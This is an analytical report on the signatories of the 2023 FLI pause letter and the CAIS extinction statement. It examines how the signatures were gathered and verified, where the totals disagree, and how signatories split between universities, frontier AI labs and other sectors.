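# What the signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement reveal about universities, companies and labs

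## The two 2023 statements and the question about their signatories

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and collected signatures. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Commentators soon called them "the pause letter" and "the extinction statement".

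The signatories included professors, company founders, writers, politicians and some of the people building the models. Journalists, diplomats and scholars have since cited the names as evidence of what universities or the AI industry think about the dangers. A list of names can't support that claim by itself, and the main difficulty is working out how much it does show.

### What FLI asked for

FLI campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. FLI's staff wrote the pause letter with advice from the heads of several other non-profits and from AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California,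 Berkeley. The other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign it, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Press coverage began on 29 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the signature of Bengio, Mila's founder, to the same day.

The letter runs to about 600 words. It calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched on 14 March, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public, to cover every important developer and to be open to outside checking. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also calls on governments to set up new regulators,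 tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research, among other measures.

FLI gave equally varied reasons in its letter, which raises machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". Anyone who signed therefore put their name to several worries, a pause and a programme of regulation. Under the proposed pause, research in general could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The companies did not pause, as FLI's executive director, Aguirre, conceded in *The Pause Letter* (2024).

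The number of signatures depends on the date of the count. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 two days later. FLI's copy of 5 May shows 27,565, and by 2026 the counter on its web page stood at 31,810. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of early signatories, gave a total of over 50,000, well above any of FLI's published counts. About 30,000 is the safer figure, after FLI removed some false entries described in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023).

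### What CAIS asked for

CAIS, a San Francisco non-profit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed by the day of release.

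The short preamble above the sentence matters more for interpreting the list of signatories than the sentence itself. In it, CAIS wrote that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to remove this obstacle. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take such risks seriously. Common knowledge requires more than many people privately holding the same view. Each person must also know that the others hold it, and know that the others know. A researcher who worries alone may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a long public list of respected names reduces that fear.

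Hendrycks told Roose that many people in AI had expressed such concerns only in private, and called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The statement first went to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then went to several of the major labs, where some employees signed it.

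### A demand and a judgement

The main difference between the texts is that FLI told particular companies to stop doing something, while CAIS made no demands. FLI described its targets as "a very small pool of actors", meaning the few developers able to train a model beyond GPT-4. An OpenAI engineer who signed the pause letter would have been publicly asking their own employer to halt its main project. The same engineer could sign the extinction statement without asking their employer to change anything. Its one sentence names no company or government and doesn't specify how to reduce the risk or how likely extinction is.

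CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", since a long list dilutes the message. He told Fortune that longer texts also give people more small details to object to. Meyer (2023) was more critical in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, writing that the brevity let the heads of AI companies sign without limiting what they could do next.

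Roose observed that few people at the leading AI labs signed the pause letter, while the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. Bengio and Russell were among those who signed both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed only the statement. He had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly contains more nuance.

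Some people at the labs surely share the worry and reject the remedy, but the signatures don't show that this is the general view there. People outside the labs also had reasons to object to the pause letter that had little to do with how much they worried. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Hendrix that a pause would be a good idea but faulted this letter for leaving out systems already in use and the harms they were causing. Andrew Ng, who runs the AI company Landing AI, opposed any moratorium and thought it unworkable without government enforcement. A count of missing names would not distinguish between these two objections.

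### How the names became evidence

CAIS, which organised the extinction statement, was the first to sort the signatories by occupation and to treat the list as a sign of who in the field was worried and who was not. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a "historic coalition of AI experts" and listed the chief executives of top AI labs, people who wrote standard textbooks, three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and AI professors from Chinese universities. It also pointed out that leaders from Meta had not signed.

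FLI made similar use of its own list. In an FAQ dated 31 March, it claims more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors as signatories. Reuters put the entire list at just over 1,800 on that date. FLI kept updating the page, so the larger figures may have been added later, or they may include names FLI had not yet published. Either way, they are hard to use as a count for any particular day.

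News reports then described a few hundred assorted signatories in a phrase. Roose's report for the New York Times opened with "a group of industry leaders". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the statement to "industry professionals", although Hinton, one of the three signatories named in the next sentence, is listed as an emeritus professor. A Washington Post story, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), presented the statement as an alarm from "the very people creating the technology". Each description fits some of the signatories, but readers of the Times would have thought of executives where readers of CAIS's release would have thought of scientists.

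Summaries of the statement became broader as they spread. Less than two weeks after it appeared, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the alarms over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, objected that Guterres had presented the statement as the uniform view of experts and left out deep divisions among them. They are right that several hundred signatures cannot establish uniformity, because there is no matching list of people who disagree.

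Academic writers have continued to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" about catastrophic risk, citing the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the extinction statement, a survey of researchers, and remarks by company leaders. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls both texts "the Pause letters" and describes them as backed by thousands of researchers. Treating the texts as one hides the most informative thing about the lists, which is that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among the people best placed to carry out a pause, but the text they signed does not mention one.

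Both lists were also campaign tools. Struckman and Kupiec report that FLI personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, and they thought the letter became famous because the experts' names made it credible. CAIS wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* that it intended its statement to establish a consensus about the risks. This was not improper, but organisers who want to build a consensus look for supporters, so their lists are a poor guide to how many people disagreed.

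### Sectors, affiliations and two obstacles

A signatory is a person whose name, or whose anonymous but verified entry, appears on one of the published lists. The affiliation is the employer or institution printed beside the name, as of the time of signing. It can leave out a lot of a signatory's background. Hinton's entry lists the University of Toronto but not Google, which he had just left after a decade.

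A sector is one of four groups into which the affiliations can be sorted:

- universities;
- frontier labs, meaning companies or divisions of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- other companies, from software firms to the picture agency Getty Images, whose chief executive signed the pause letter;
- non-profits and government, which take in both FLI's own staff and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress who signed the extinction statement.

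Frontier labs need a group separate from the rest of industry because the pause letter was aimed at them. A Getty Images executive who signed it was asking other companies to pause, while a DeepMind researcher who signed it was asking their own employer to.

Even a perfectly sorted list leaves two obstacles. The first is self-selection. Signatories chose to sign, so their views may differ from those of colleagues who saw the same text and did not. The second is social pressure. Employers and colleagues can reward or punish a signature, so whether people sign may depend on the consequences they expect as well as on what they believe. Hinton held back from criticising companies while he was at Google, and critics have suggested that lab leaders had something to gain from the publicity.

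### From a list of names to a claim about a sector

Suppose someone wants to show that university researchers worry more about extinction from AI than employees of frontier labs do, and has only the two lists to start from. The argument has to go through these steps:

1. Get the lists in a form that can be trusted, with false and duplicate entries gone and a known date attached.
2. Assign each signatory to a sector by affiliation, and decide what to do with people who have two employers or none.
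3. Divide the number of signatories in each sector by the number of people there who could have signed. Fifty names from a lab with 500 researchers and fifty from a university system with 50,000 are the same count, but the rates differ by a factor of a hundred.
4. Work out which belief a signature expresses. For the pause letter it might be fear of extinction, dislike of the race between companies, or a wish for regulation.
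5. Allow for self-selection, including the fact that some people never received an invitation and others never heard of the text in time.
6. Allow for pressure, which may well differ between a tenured professor and an employee with shares in the company.
7. Compare the result with surveys, in which researchers put the same questions to people whether or not they had signed anything. Surveys have a selection problem of their own, because many of the people invited do not answer.

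## How the lists were gathered, checked and corrected

FLI let anyone sign the pause letter, and at first it published names before checking them. CAIS was more selective with the extinction statement and checked email addresses before publishing names. But the stored copies of its list range from 50 names to about 690, and even the longest may be missing some.

### Whom FLI invited

The Future of Life Institute collected names in two rounds. It first invited hundreds of people privately, then put a form on its website for anyone to fill in. It was still accepting signatures there in August 2026. Almost all of the some 30,000 names must have come from the public round, since the private invitations went to only a few hundred people.

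FLI doesn't seem to have published a list of the people it invited, but the early signatories give some idea of the networks it used. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, an early reprint on a trade news site, preserves the top of the list in order. The names there include two of FLI's founders, Tallinn and Tegmark, and Valerie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila, whose founder Bengio had advised FLI on the text.

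MIT, where Tegmark teaches, also seems to have supplied many early names. For their interview study, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, made up of the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory linked to MIT. That implies about forty MIT names beyond the first hundred, a lot for one university. FLI probably started with people its founders and advisers knew, though some of the forty may have heard of the letter from colleagues. Such uneven invitations would distort any comparison between sectors.

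### Forged names on the pause letter

FLI had circulated the letter under a press embargo, but someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended, when the signature form was already working. Commenters in *FLI open letter*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, complained that the form published names before anyone had verified them.

The most damaging forgery was Sam Altman's signature. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Altman's and Bill Gates's names both appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's also appeared near the top.

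TIME also noticed Altman's name appear and then disappear. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported that no OpenAI employees had signed as of that Tuesday. The forged entry would therefore have made OpenAI's chief executive its only signatory to a letter asking the company to stop.

Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign either the pause letter or the extinction statement. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* named both among the people pranksters had impersonated. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter linked to LeCun's Twitter post about the false entry, and another noted that FLI had already deleted it. A third thought most of the damage to FLI's reputation had been done by then, because LeCun had heard about the entry.

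Altman and Gates both appear on the extinction statement, and Meyer listed Altman first among its signatories on the day of release. A researcher who combined the two lists using the first press reports about the pause letter could easily but mistakenly count either man as having signed both texts.

Some disputes concerned genuine signatures. Gorrell noted that a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, signed the pause letter, so his entry belongs on the list. Mostaque had posted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea, which might look like a denial that he signed.

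### What FLI did about it

In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute blamed the leak. It said that people had maliciously added some names before the institute was ready to publish widely, and that it had improved its process. The leak can't explain everything, because Altman's name appeared for the second time, and Ja Rule's appeared, after the embargo ended.

A simpler cause of the fake signatures is that FLI published names first and deleted fakes later. One commenter in the LessWrong thread had helped run an earlier online petition, where two volunteers read every name before adding it and held back any they doubted. New names appeared only every hour or two, but the checks kept out a number of fakes.

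FLI moved towards that approach within a day or so. It kept collecting names but stopped displaying new ones, and posted a notice that its vetting had to catch up. It also said in the notice that it had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top. In the FAQ, too, it vouches only for the names "on top of the list".

Vice reported a broader assurance that FLI had verified "all signatories" through direct communication. The remark comes just after the names of some well-known supporters and probably refers to them, since FLI could hardly have contacted tens of thousands of people in a few days. Even the promise about the top names can't apply to the first hours, when those names included Altman and Gates.

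Reporters relied largely on FLI to confirm who had signed. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) attributed its list of confirmed signatories to FLI, and Perrigo warned that TIME could not verify every signature.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains on a 2026 page how it now checks signatures on its open letters. It calls a signature "verified" if FLI has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration of having signed. Every other published signature must pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. FLI may not have applied all of these checks to the names it received in March 2023.

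An email check shows that somebody controls an address, but not that they work where they say they do, so a person with a free email account could claim any employer. People noticed the well-known forgeries because the victims were famous and strangers were reading the top of the list. Nobody would have reported an invented software engineer at a medium-sized company. Probably few such entries remain after FLI's review, but there seems to be no published estimate.

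### Why the totals differ

Once FLI was collecting names faster than it displayed them, the number of names submitted exceeded the number shown on the page. Confusing the two totals probably explains most of the disagreement between the published figures.

Kahn's figure of more than 1,100, from 29 March, counts names on the page. Gorrell saw about the same number under the notice, so the display had apparently stopped there. Kahn's figure is the smallest published total and the least reliable, because many of those names went up before FLI had a working check. Two days later Reuters gave a figure of more than 1,800, which suggests that FLI had begun to clear the backlog. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted an "overhang in signatures due to processing" around this time.

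Vice's total of more than 30,000, from the same week, was most likely a count of submissions. It can't be a count of displayed names, because FLI's own copy of 5 May shows only 27,565.

The "over 50,000" that Struckman and Kupiec gave less than two months after publication probably also counts submissions. They cite no source beyond the letter itself. If it does count submissions, the gap of more than 20,000 between their figure and the one on FLI's page would consist of duplicates, spam, unconfirmed addresses and names still waiting for review. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who had seen the campaign from the inside expected it to reach 100,000, a forecast that also seems to be based on submissions.

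The best total for checked names is therefore 31,810, as long as "checked" means an email check and a quick review. Aguirre's "more than 30,000", from March 2024, is consistent with it. The count has also stopped changing. An old copy of *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of its campaigns, gives the same number. That copy lists nothing later than February 2024, so it probably predates FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025. For a study of the letter's reception in spring 2023, the 5 May count of 27,565 is the better figure.

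### How CAIS chose and checked its names

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also had a form on its website, but CAIS sorted the names it published under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", neither of which fits an ordinary member of the public. People who filled in the form were told that they would receive a verification email and might wait a little before their names appeared. CAIS therefore checked names before publishing them, which FLI had failed to do on its first day.

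A smaller list of better-known people is also easier to check, as a commenter who had signed the pause letter pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hinton and a former president of Estonia are easy to check, but CAIS used "notable" loosely. Its list includes a professor of art at Wright State University and the chief information officer of a company called Belmark. Being a professor or a senior manager usually seems to have been enough to qualify. For these less famous people, CAIS had to rely on the email check or look them up.

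CAIS doesn't seem to have published its invitations either, but the order of the names offers a clue to how the statement spread beyond the first few experts and the major labs. The first fifty or so signatories are mostly famous or senior people. Further down, colleagues often appear together. In one stretch of eleven signatories, nine are from the University of Toronto. Four employees of Anthropic are listed in a row, and so are the president and three directors of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Perhaps colleagues passed the statement around, CAIS wrote to one institution at a time, or CAIS grouped the names when it added them. If colleagues did pass it around, one keen employee could have brought in a dozen signatures, while a similar lab without such a person might have none.

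### Which copy to use

One stored copy of the extinction statement, from October 2024, has about 690 names. The other, the Center for AI Safety's page as stored in January 2026, shows only fifty, which a reader could easily mistake for the whole list.

The fifty names are the first 49 from the longer copy, followed by Dan Hendrycks, who is about 190th there. The 50th name in the longer copy is a former prime minister of Nepal, so CAIS seems to have picked which names to display, or at least to have changed the order.

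The short copy shows whom CAIS put at the head of its campaign, but it overstates the labs' share of signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ twelve of the fifty people on it, about a quarter, but closer to one in six of those on the longer copy. Lab leaders come first because they are famous, and most of the professors come later.

The October 2024 copy is the one to use for comparing sectors, but it may be incomplete. It ends with a "Show More" button, which suggests that the website loaded the list in portions and that some names may be missing from the copy. If the missing signatories were mostly less well known, the labs' share would look slightly too high.

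It is also a poor record of the statement as it stood on 30 May 2023. The list had about 350 names that day and has since almost doubled. Two entries give the employer as xAI, which Elon Musk announced only in July 2023. Either those two people signed late or CAIS updated their affiliations afterwards, in which case it may have updated others too. Anyone who wants to know where signatories worked in May 2023 needs a copy from the day of release.

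The EMSNow reprint of the pause letter is enough to identify the most prominent early supporters, most of whom FLI says it verified directly. Counting signatories by employer requires the full list, which FLI links to from the letter's page. The page itself gives only the total, so a saved copy of it can't be used to study names.

Anyone using one of these copies should record the date it was saved, not just the date on the document. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but FLI released it about six days later. It also helps to record the total shown on the page, the number of names in the file, and whether they are in order of prominence. Recording the final name on the list lets someone with a different copy check whether either one is cut short.

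## Sorting the signatories into universities, companies and labs

More than half of the people who signed the extinction statement are listed with a university or public research institute. About one in six works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. By contrast, the only frontier-lab employees on the pause letter, in the copies whose signatures can be counted, are three DeepMind researchers.

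Two careful people could count the same names and get different totals. Roger Grosse has posts at both the University of Toronto and Anthropic. Sam Altman runs one of the best-known AI labs, but CAIS does not label him an AI scientist. Decisions about cases like these matter most for the labs, because removing two names from a lab's total of fifteen would change it considerably.

### Rules for sorting the names

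The counts below follow these rules:

1. Use the employer printed beside the name, even if the person is known to have another.
2. Count each person once, however often the name appears.
3. Put anyone with a job at a frontier lab under that lab, even if a university comes first in the entry.
4. For everyone else with two employers, use the first one.
5. Ignore board seats.
6. Leave founders, retired staff and emeritus professors with the organisation in their entry.
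7. Put public research institutes, such as CERN and France's CNRS, with the universities.
8. Put subsidiaries that use their own name with the other companies.

The first rule loses some information, but looking people up would mostly correct the entries of famous signatories, who are easy to find, and leave the list unevenly accurate. The third rule is more debatable. It is there because a professor who also works at Anthropic, unlike most professors, has a stake in what the labs do.

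### The extinction statement

These totals are from the October 2024 copy of the list, which has 689 names and may be missing some at the end. The last column is the number of people in each group whom the Center for AI Safety labels "AI Scientists". Nearly everyone else is labeled "Other Notable Figures", and two people have no label.

| Affiliation | All signatories | Labelled "AI Scientists" |
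|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 388 | 163 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 14 |
| Rest of Google | 22 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 |
| Other companies | 76 | 19 |
| Non-profits, government and others | 85 | 10 |
| Total | 689 | 310 |

The university figure could easily be off by about five. Mila, for example, counts here as a research institute, but it would also fit among the non-profits. The last row also includes a few people with no obvious employer, such as the musician Grimes.

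Google DeepMind has far more signatories than any other employer. The University of Toronto and the University of Oxford have about fifteen each, and the rest of the academics come from well over a hundred institutions. University signatories outnumber those from the three labs by 3.6 to one, but because they are spread across so many more employers, the ratio doesn't show that support for the statement was stronger at a typical university than at a typical lab.

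Some of the smaller groups also have a high share of senior people. Microsoft's six signatories include its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Both xAI signatories are co-founders. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders and executives signed alongside many ordinary technical staff.

Meta's two signatories are Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, and Angie French, a director of marketing science. The Center for AI Safety's remark that Meta's leaders had not signed was fair, though it could be misread as saying that nobody at Meta signed. Neither of the two ran AI research at the company, and they may have signed after the press release anyway. Two people are too few to support any claim about opinion inside Meta, except that at least one of its AI researchers was willing to sign.

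### AI researchers and other professors

Of the 388 academics, 163 (42 percent) have the "AI Scientists" label. Going by the job titles in their entries, the other 225 include about 25 philosophers, about 20 physicists and astronomers, and about 20 people in medicine and health research, as well as lawyers, economists, psychologists and climate scientists. The New York University philosopher David Chalmers and the Cambridge physicist Martin Rees are among the 225.

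These people's signatures are poor evidence of what AI researchers believe, though some of them have thought about extinction for longer than most computer scientists have. Anyone who cites the statement to show that "academics who work on AI" are worried should first exclude more than half of the academic names.

The mix of subjects probably also reflects how CAIS gathered names. People in the same field often appear together on the list although they work at different universities. At one point seven economists and legal scholars from Yale, Virginia, Cambridge, Oxford and Pennsylvania appear in a row, and elsewhere there are runs of physicists, philosophers and psychologists. Colleagues passing the statement around a department wouldn't produce that pattern. If CAIS approached people one field at a time, the large number of philosophers may reflect whom it contacted more than what philosophers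 think about AI.

CAIS's labels are convenient for separating the AI researchers from the other signatories, but some are odd. Altman is an "Other Notable Figure", and so is Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who also run labs, are "AI Scientists". That makes sense if the label describes a person's background, because Hassabis and Amodei were researchers before they ran labs and Altman was not. It makes less sense for Tomas Pfister, the head of AI research at Google Cloud, who is an "Other Notable Figure", or for French, the marketing director at Meta, who is an "AI Scientist".

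The universities have similar problems. About a dozen professors of computing are outside the "AI Scientists" group, including James Mickens of Harvard and Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford. That could be right, since many computer scientists don't work on AI. But the group includes a professor in the economics and business faculty at Zagreb and a professor of medical physics at Patras, who may well use AI in their research. CAIS doesn't seem to have explained how it assigned the labels. Adding all the computing professors to the group would raise the number of academic AI researchers from 163 to about 175, so the errors probably make little difference overall.

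Counting only AI scientists raises the three labs' share of the statement's signatories from 16 percent (108 of 689) to 31 percent (95 of 310), because almost all of the lab employees count as AI scientists and most of the professors don't. Both figures are accurate, so someone could use the lower one to present the statement as a warning from academia or the higher one to present it as a warning from the industry.

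### People who fit more than one group

Five signatories have both a university post and a job at a frontier lab. David Silver, Elad Hazan and Karl Tuyls are at Google DeepMind, and Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse are at Anthropic. Under the rules above, all five count as lab employees.

Counting them as academics instead would lower DeepMind's total from 64 to 61 and Anthropic's from 15 to 13. Anthropic would lose 13 percent of its signatories, while the universities would gain about 1 percent. Splitting each person equally between the two employers would give the labs 105.5 names and the universities 390.5, which is probably the fairest method if the only aim is to describe the list. It is awkward for studying the signatories' opinions, because one person's views can't be divided between two employers.

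Sorting signatories by the first employer listed would treat companies unevenly. Silver's entry lists DeepMind before University College London, and Tuyls's also starts with DeepMind. The entries for Hazan, Bowman and Grosse begin with Princeton, New York University and Toronto. The rule would therefore exclude both of Anthropic's professors but only one of DeepMind's three, just because of the order in which their employers were entered on a form.

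Board members have influence over a lab without working there. Adam D'Angelo is listed as "CEO, Quora, and board member, OpenAI". This report counts him as a signatory from another company because the lab group is meant to cover staff. Including him would raise OpenAI's count from 29 to 30. A study of who could have slowed a lab down should include him, because a board member would matter more to that question than most of the 29 employees.

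Founders are harder to place because people often keep the title long after they have left. Jaan Tallinn signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of Skype, which puts him with the companies. But his work on AI risk has little to do with Skype, and his entry on the pause letter also lists FLI and a research centre at Cambridge. Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter as a co-founder of Apple. It is reasonable to count him with the companies, but his signature is not evidence of Apple's position or its engineers' views.

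Any comparison of the two lists will show some people changing sector without changing jobs. Anthony Aguirre was a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the executive director of FLI. He counts as an academic on the pause letter, where his entry gives the professorship first, and as non-profit staff on the extinction statement, which lists only his FLI job.

Another 41 of the academics are emeritus or retired, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A description of who signed should include them, but they should be left out when calculating the share of current university staff who signed, because the staff total excludes them. Identifying them can be difficult. Robert Duin of Delft University of Technology, for example, signed the pause letter as a retired professor and the extinction statement as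 a professor.

The number of lab signatories depends most on which companies count as frontier labs. Counting only DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gives 108. Adding everyone at Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the rest of Google raises the total to 140. The larger group includes Google Research, which does a lot of work on AI, but also people such as the legal lead of Google's Checks product. The smaller group better matches "people who build the most capable models", though it must leave out a few of them.

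On the simplest count, academics outnumber frontier-lab staff by 3.6 to one. Counting only AI scientists reduces the ratio to 1.7, and then using the broader group of companies reduces it to 1.4. Also leaving out the 16 emeritus or retired academics among the AI scientists reduces it to about 1.25. Academics outnumber company staff on all of these definitions, but by a wide margin on only some of them.

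### The pause letter

Saved copies of the Future of Life Institute's page for the pause letter lack the signatories' names, so only a partial count is possible. Two shorter lists give some idea of who signed.

The first list is a sample of the most prominent signatories, 111 names that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) selected and printed in its 5 May 2023 copy of the letter. The second is a blog post, careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which reproduces 1,377 entries from the first days of the campaign. That is about 5 percent of the signatures FLI had counted by May, and some of the entries are duplicates.

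| Affiliation | FLI's prominent signatories | Early list on the blog |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and public research institutes | 71 | roughly 500 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of Google | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 3 |
| Amazon | 0 | 3 |
| Other companies | 19 | not counted |
| Non-profits, government and others | 18 | not counted |
| Total | 111 | 1,377 entries |

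The three people at DeepMind are the research scientists Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. The same three are on both lists, and all three later signed the extinction statement. Krakovna also co-founded FLI, so at least one of them had a close connection to the organisers.

Three is a minimum, because the other 95 percent of the names could include more lab employees and some people gave no employer. János Kramár signed the pause letter with only a name, and a person of that name was a senior research engineer at Google in 2026. An engineer worried about annoying an employer could have left out the affiliation on purpose. The safest conclusion about OpenAI and Anthropic is that none of their staff appear under their employer's name among the prominent or early signatories.

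The engineers at the larger technology companies are easy to overlook among hundreds of other software developers. Meta's three were a head of design for responsible AI, a machine-learning engineer and a senior software engineer. Google's four were Nancy Chang, a research scientist, and three software engineers. Judging by their job titles, most of these people were not working on models like GPT-4.

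The Microsoft total shows why duplicate entries need to be read before they are deleted. Petr Hudecek appears twice with the same job, so one entry can be removed. Michal Cerbak also appears twice, first as a senior test engineer at Microsoft and then as a former Microsoft employee. The second entry looks like a correction, so he is not among the seven. A program that kept the first entry for each name would have counted him. In a different kind of error, Elias Sundqvist has the same description as Timothy Wirth, a retired US senator, presumably because someone pasted it into the wrong row.

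The number of academics on the blog's list depends heavily on where the copy stops, because they make up about two thirds of the first 500 entries but only about a fifth of the rest. Professors and chief executives come first, followed by researchers and engineers, then students, artists, retired people and many others with no occupation. Multiplying the early figures by twenty to estimate the whole list would give the letter about 10,000 academic signatories, which is much too high because the share of academics starts falling well before the copy ends.

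FLI's sample of 111 isn't a good guide to the whole either, and it doesn't select prominent people very consistently. FLI appears to have picked roughly the first two thirds individually, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The last 44, who include an adjunct associate professor of physics in Norway, are in nearly the same order as a stretch of the early list, so FLI seems to have kept a block of early professors. That raises the academic share and gave scientists who signed in the first few days a much better chance of being listed as prominent than equally well-known ones who signed in April.

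Judging by their entries or the extinction statement, only about thirty of the 71 academics in the sample work in AI or computer science. That proportion is close to the 42 percent on the extinction statement. The others in the sample include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a specialist in molecular evolution and several physicists. FLI claimed more than 1,500 professors in its FAQ but didn't say how many studied AI. If the sample is typical, which is doubtful, fewer than half did.

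### Comparing the two lists

DeepMind has three signatures on the pause letter and Google DeepMind has 64 on the extinction statement, but some of that difference comes from a reorganisation. In April 2023, between the two texts, Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research team. People who would have signed the pause letter as Google employees could sign the extinction statement two months later as Google DeepMind employees without having changed jobs.

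Counting all of Google as one group avoids the problem. Google then has seven names on the early pause letter list and 86 on the extinction statement. OpenAI has none on the early list and 29 on the statement, and Anthropic has none and 15.

The lists also differ in length, how the organisers recruited people and how long they stayed open, so these numbers can't give an exact ratio. But the gap is too large for the sorting rules to explain. Moving every professor with two jobs and including every doubtful subsidiary would add or remove only a handful of people, not enough to raise the number of lab employees from three to a hundred.

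### Affiliations go out of date

Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as computer science professors at the University of California, Berkeley. By July 2026 they were executives at Google and Meta. Their names and new jobs appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's saved copy of a statement by AI company staff about building the means to slow AI development.

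Dragan's entry there reads "VP, AI Safety & Alignment, Google", while Fortune (2026) called Dragan the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Both descriptions can be correct, but they would go in different rows of the first table. The 2026 list puts DeepMind's staff under Google, so only the combined figure for Google and DeepMind can be compared with 2023.

Matching the names on the two lists produces 44 people who signed both the extinction statement and the 2026 one. Thirteen of them had a new employer. This table shows where the same 44 people worked each time:

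| Employer | Extinction statement | July 2026 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 21 | 17 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 19 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines | 0 | 1 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 |
| Non-profits | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 44 |

Nine of the thirteen went to Anthropic. Four of those came from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had led its alignment team. The ninth, Joseph Carlsmith, came from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Of the others, John Schulman left OpenAI and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Karan Singhal went from Google Research to OpenAI.

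The table counts the same people, all of whom signed both times. The total nearly doubled at Anthropic and fell by 40 percent at OpenAI because some of them changed employers, so the totals don't measure a change in concern at either company.

A few matches could be wrong, since they rest on names alone and some names, such as Daniel Freeman, are fairly common. Some matches are probably also missing, because 267 of the 1,134 people on the saved 2026 list are anonymous.

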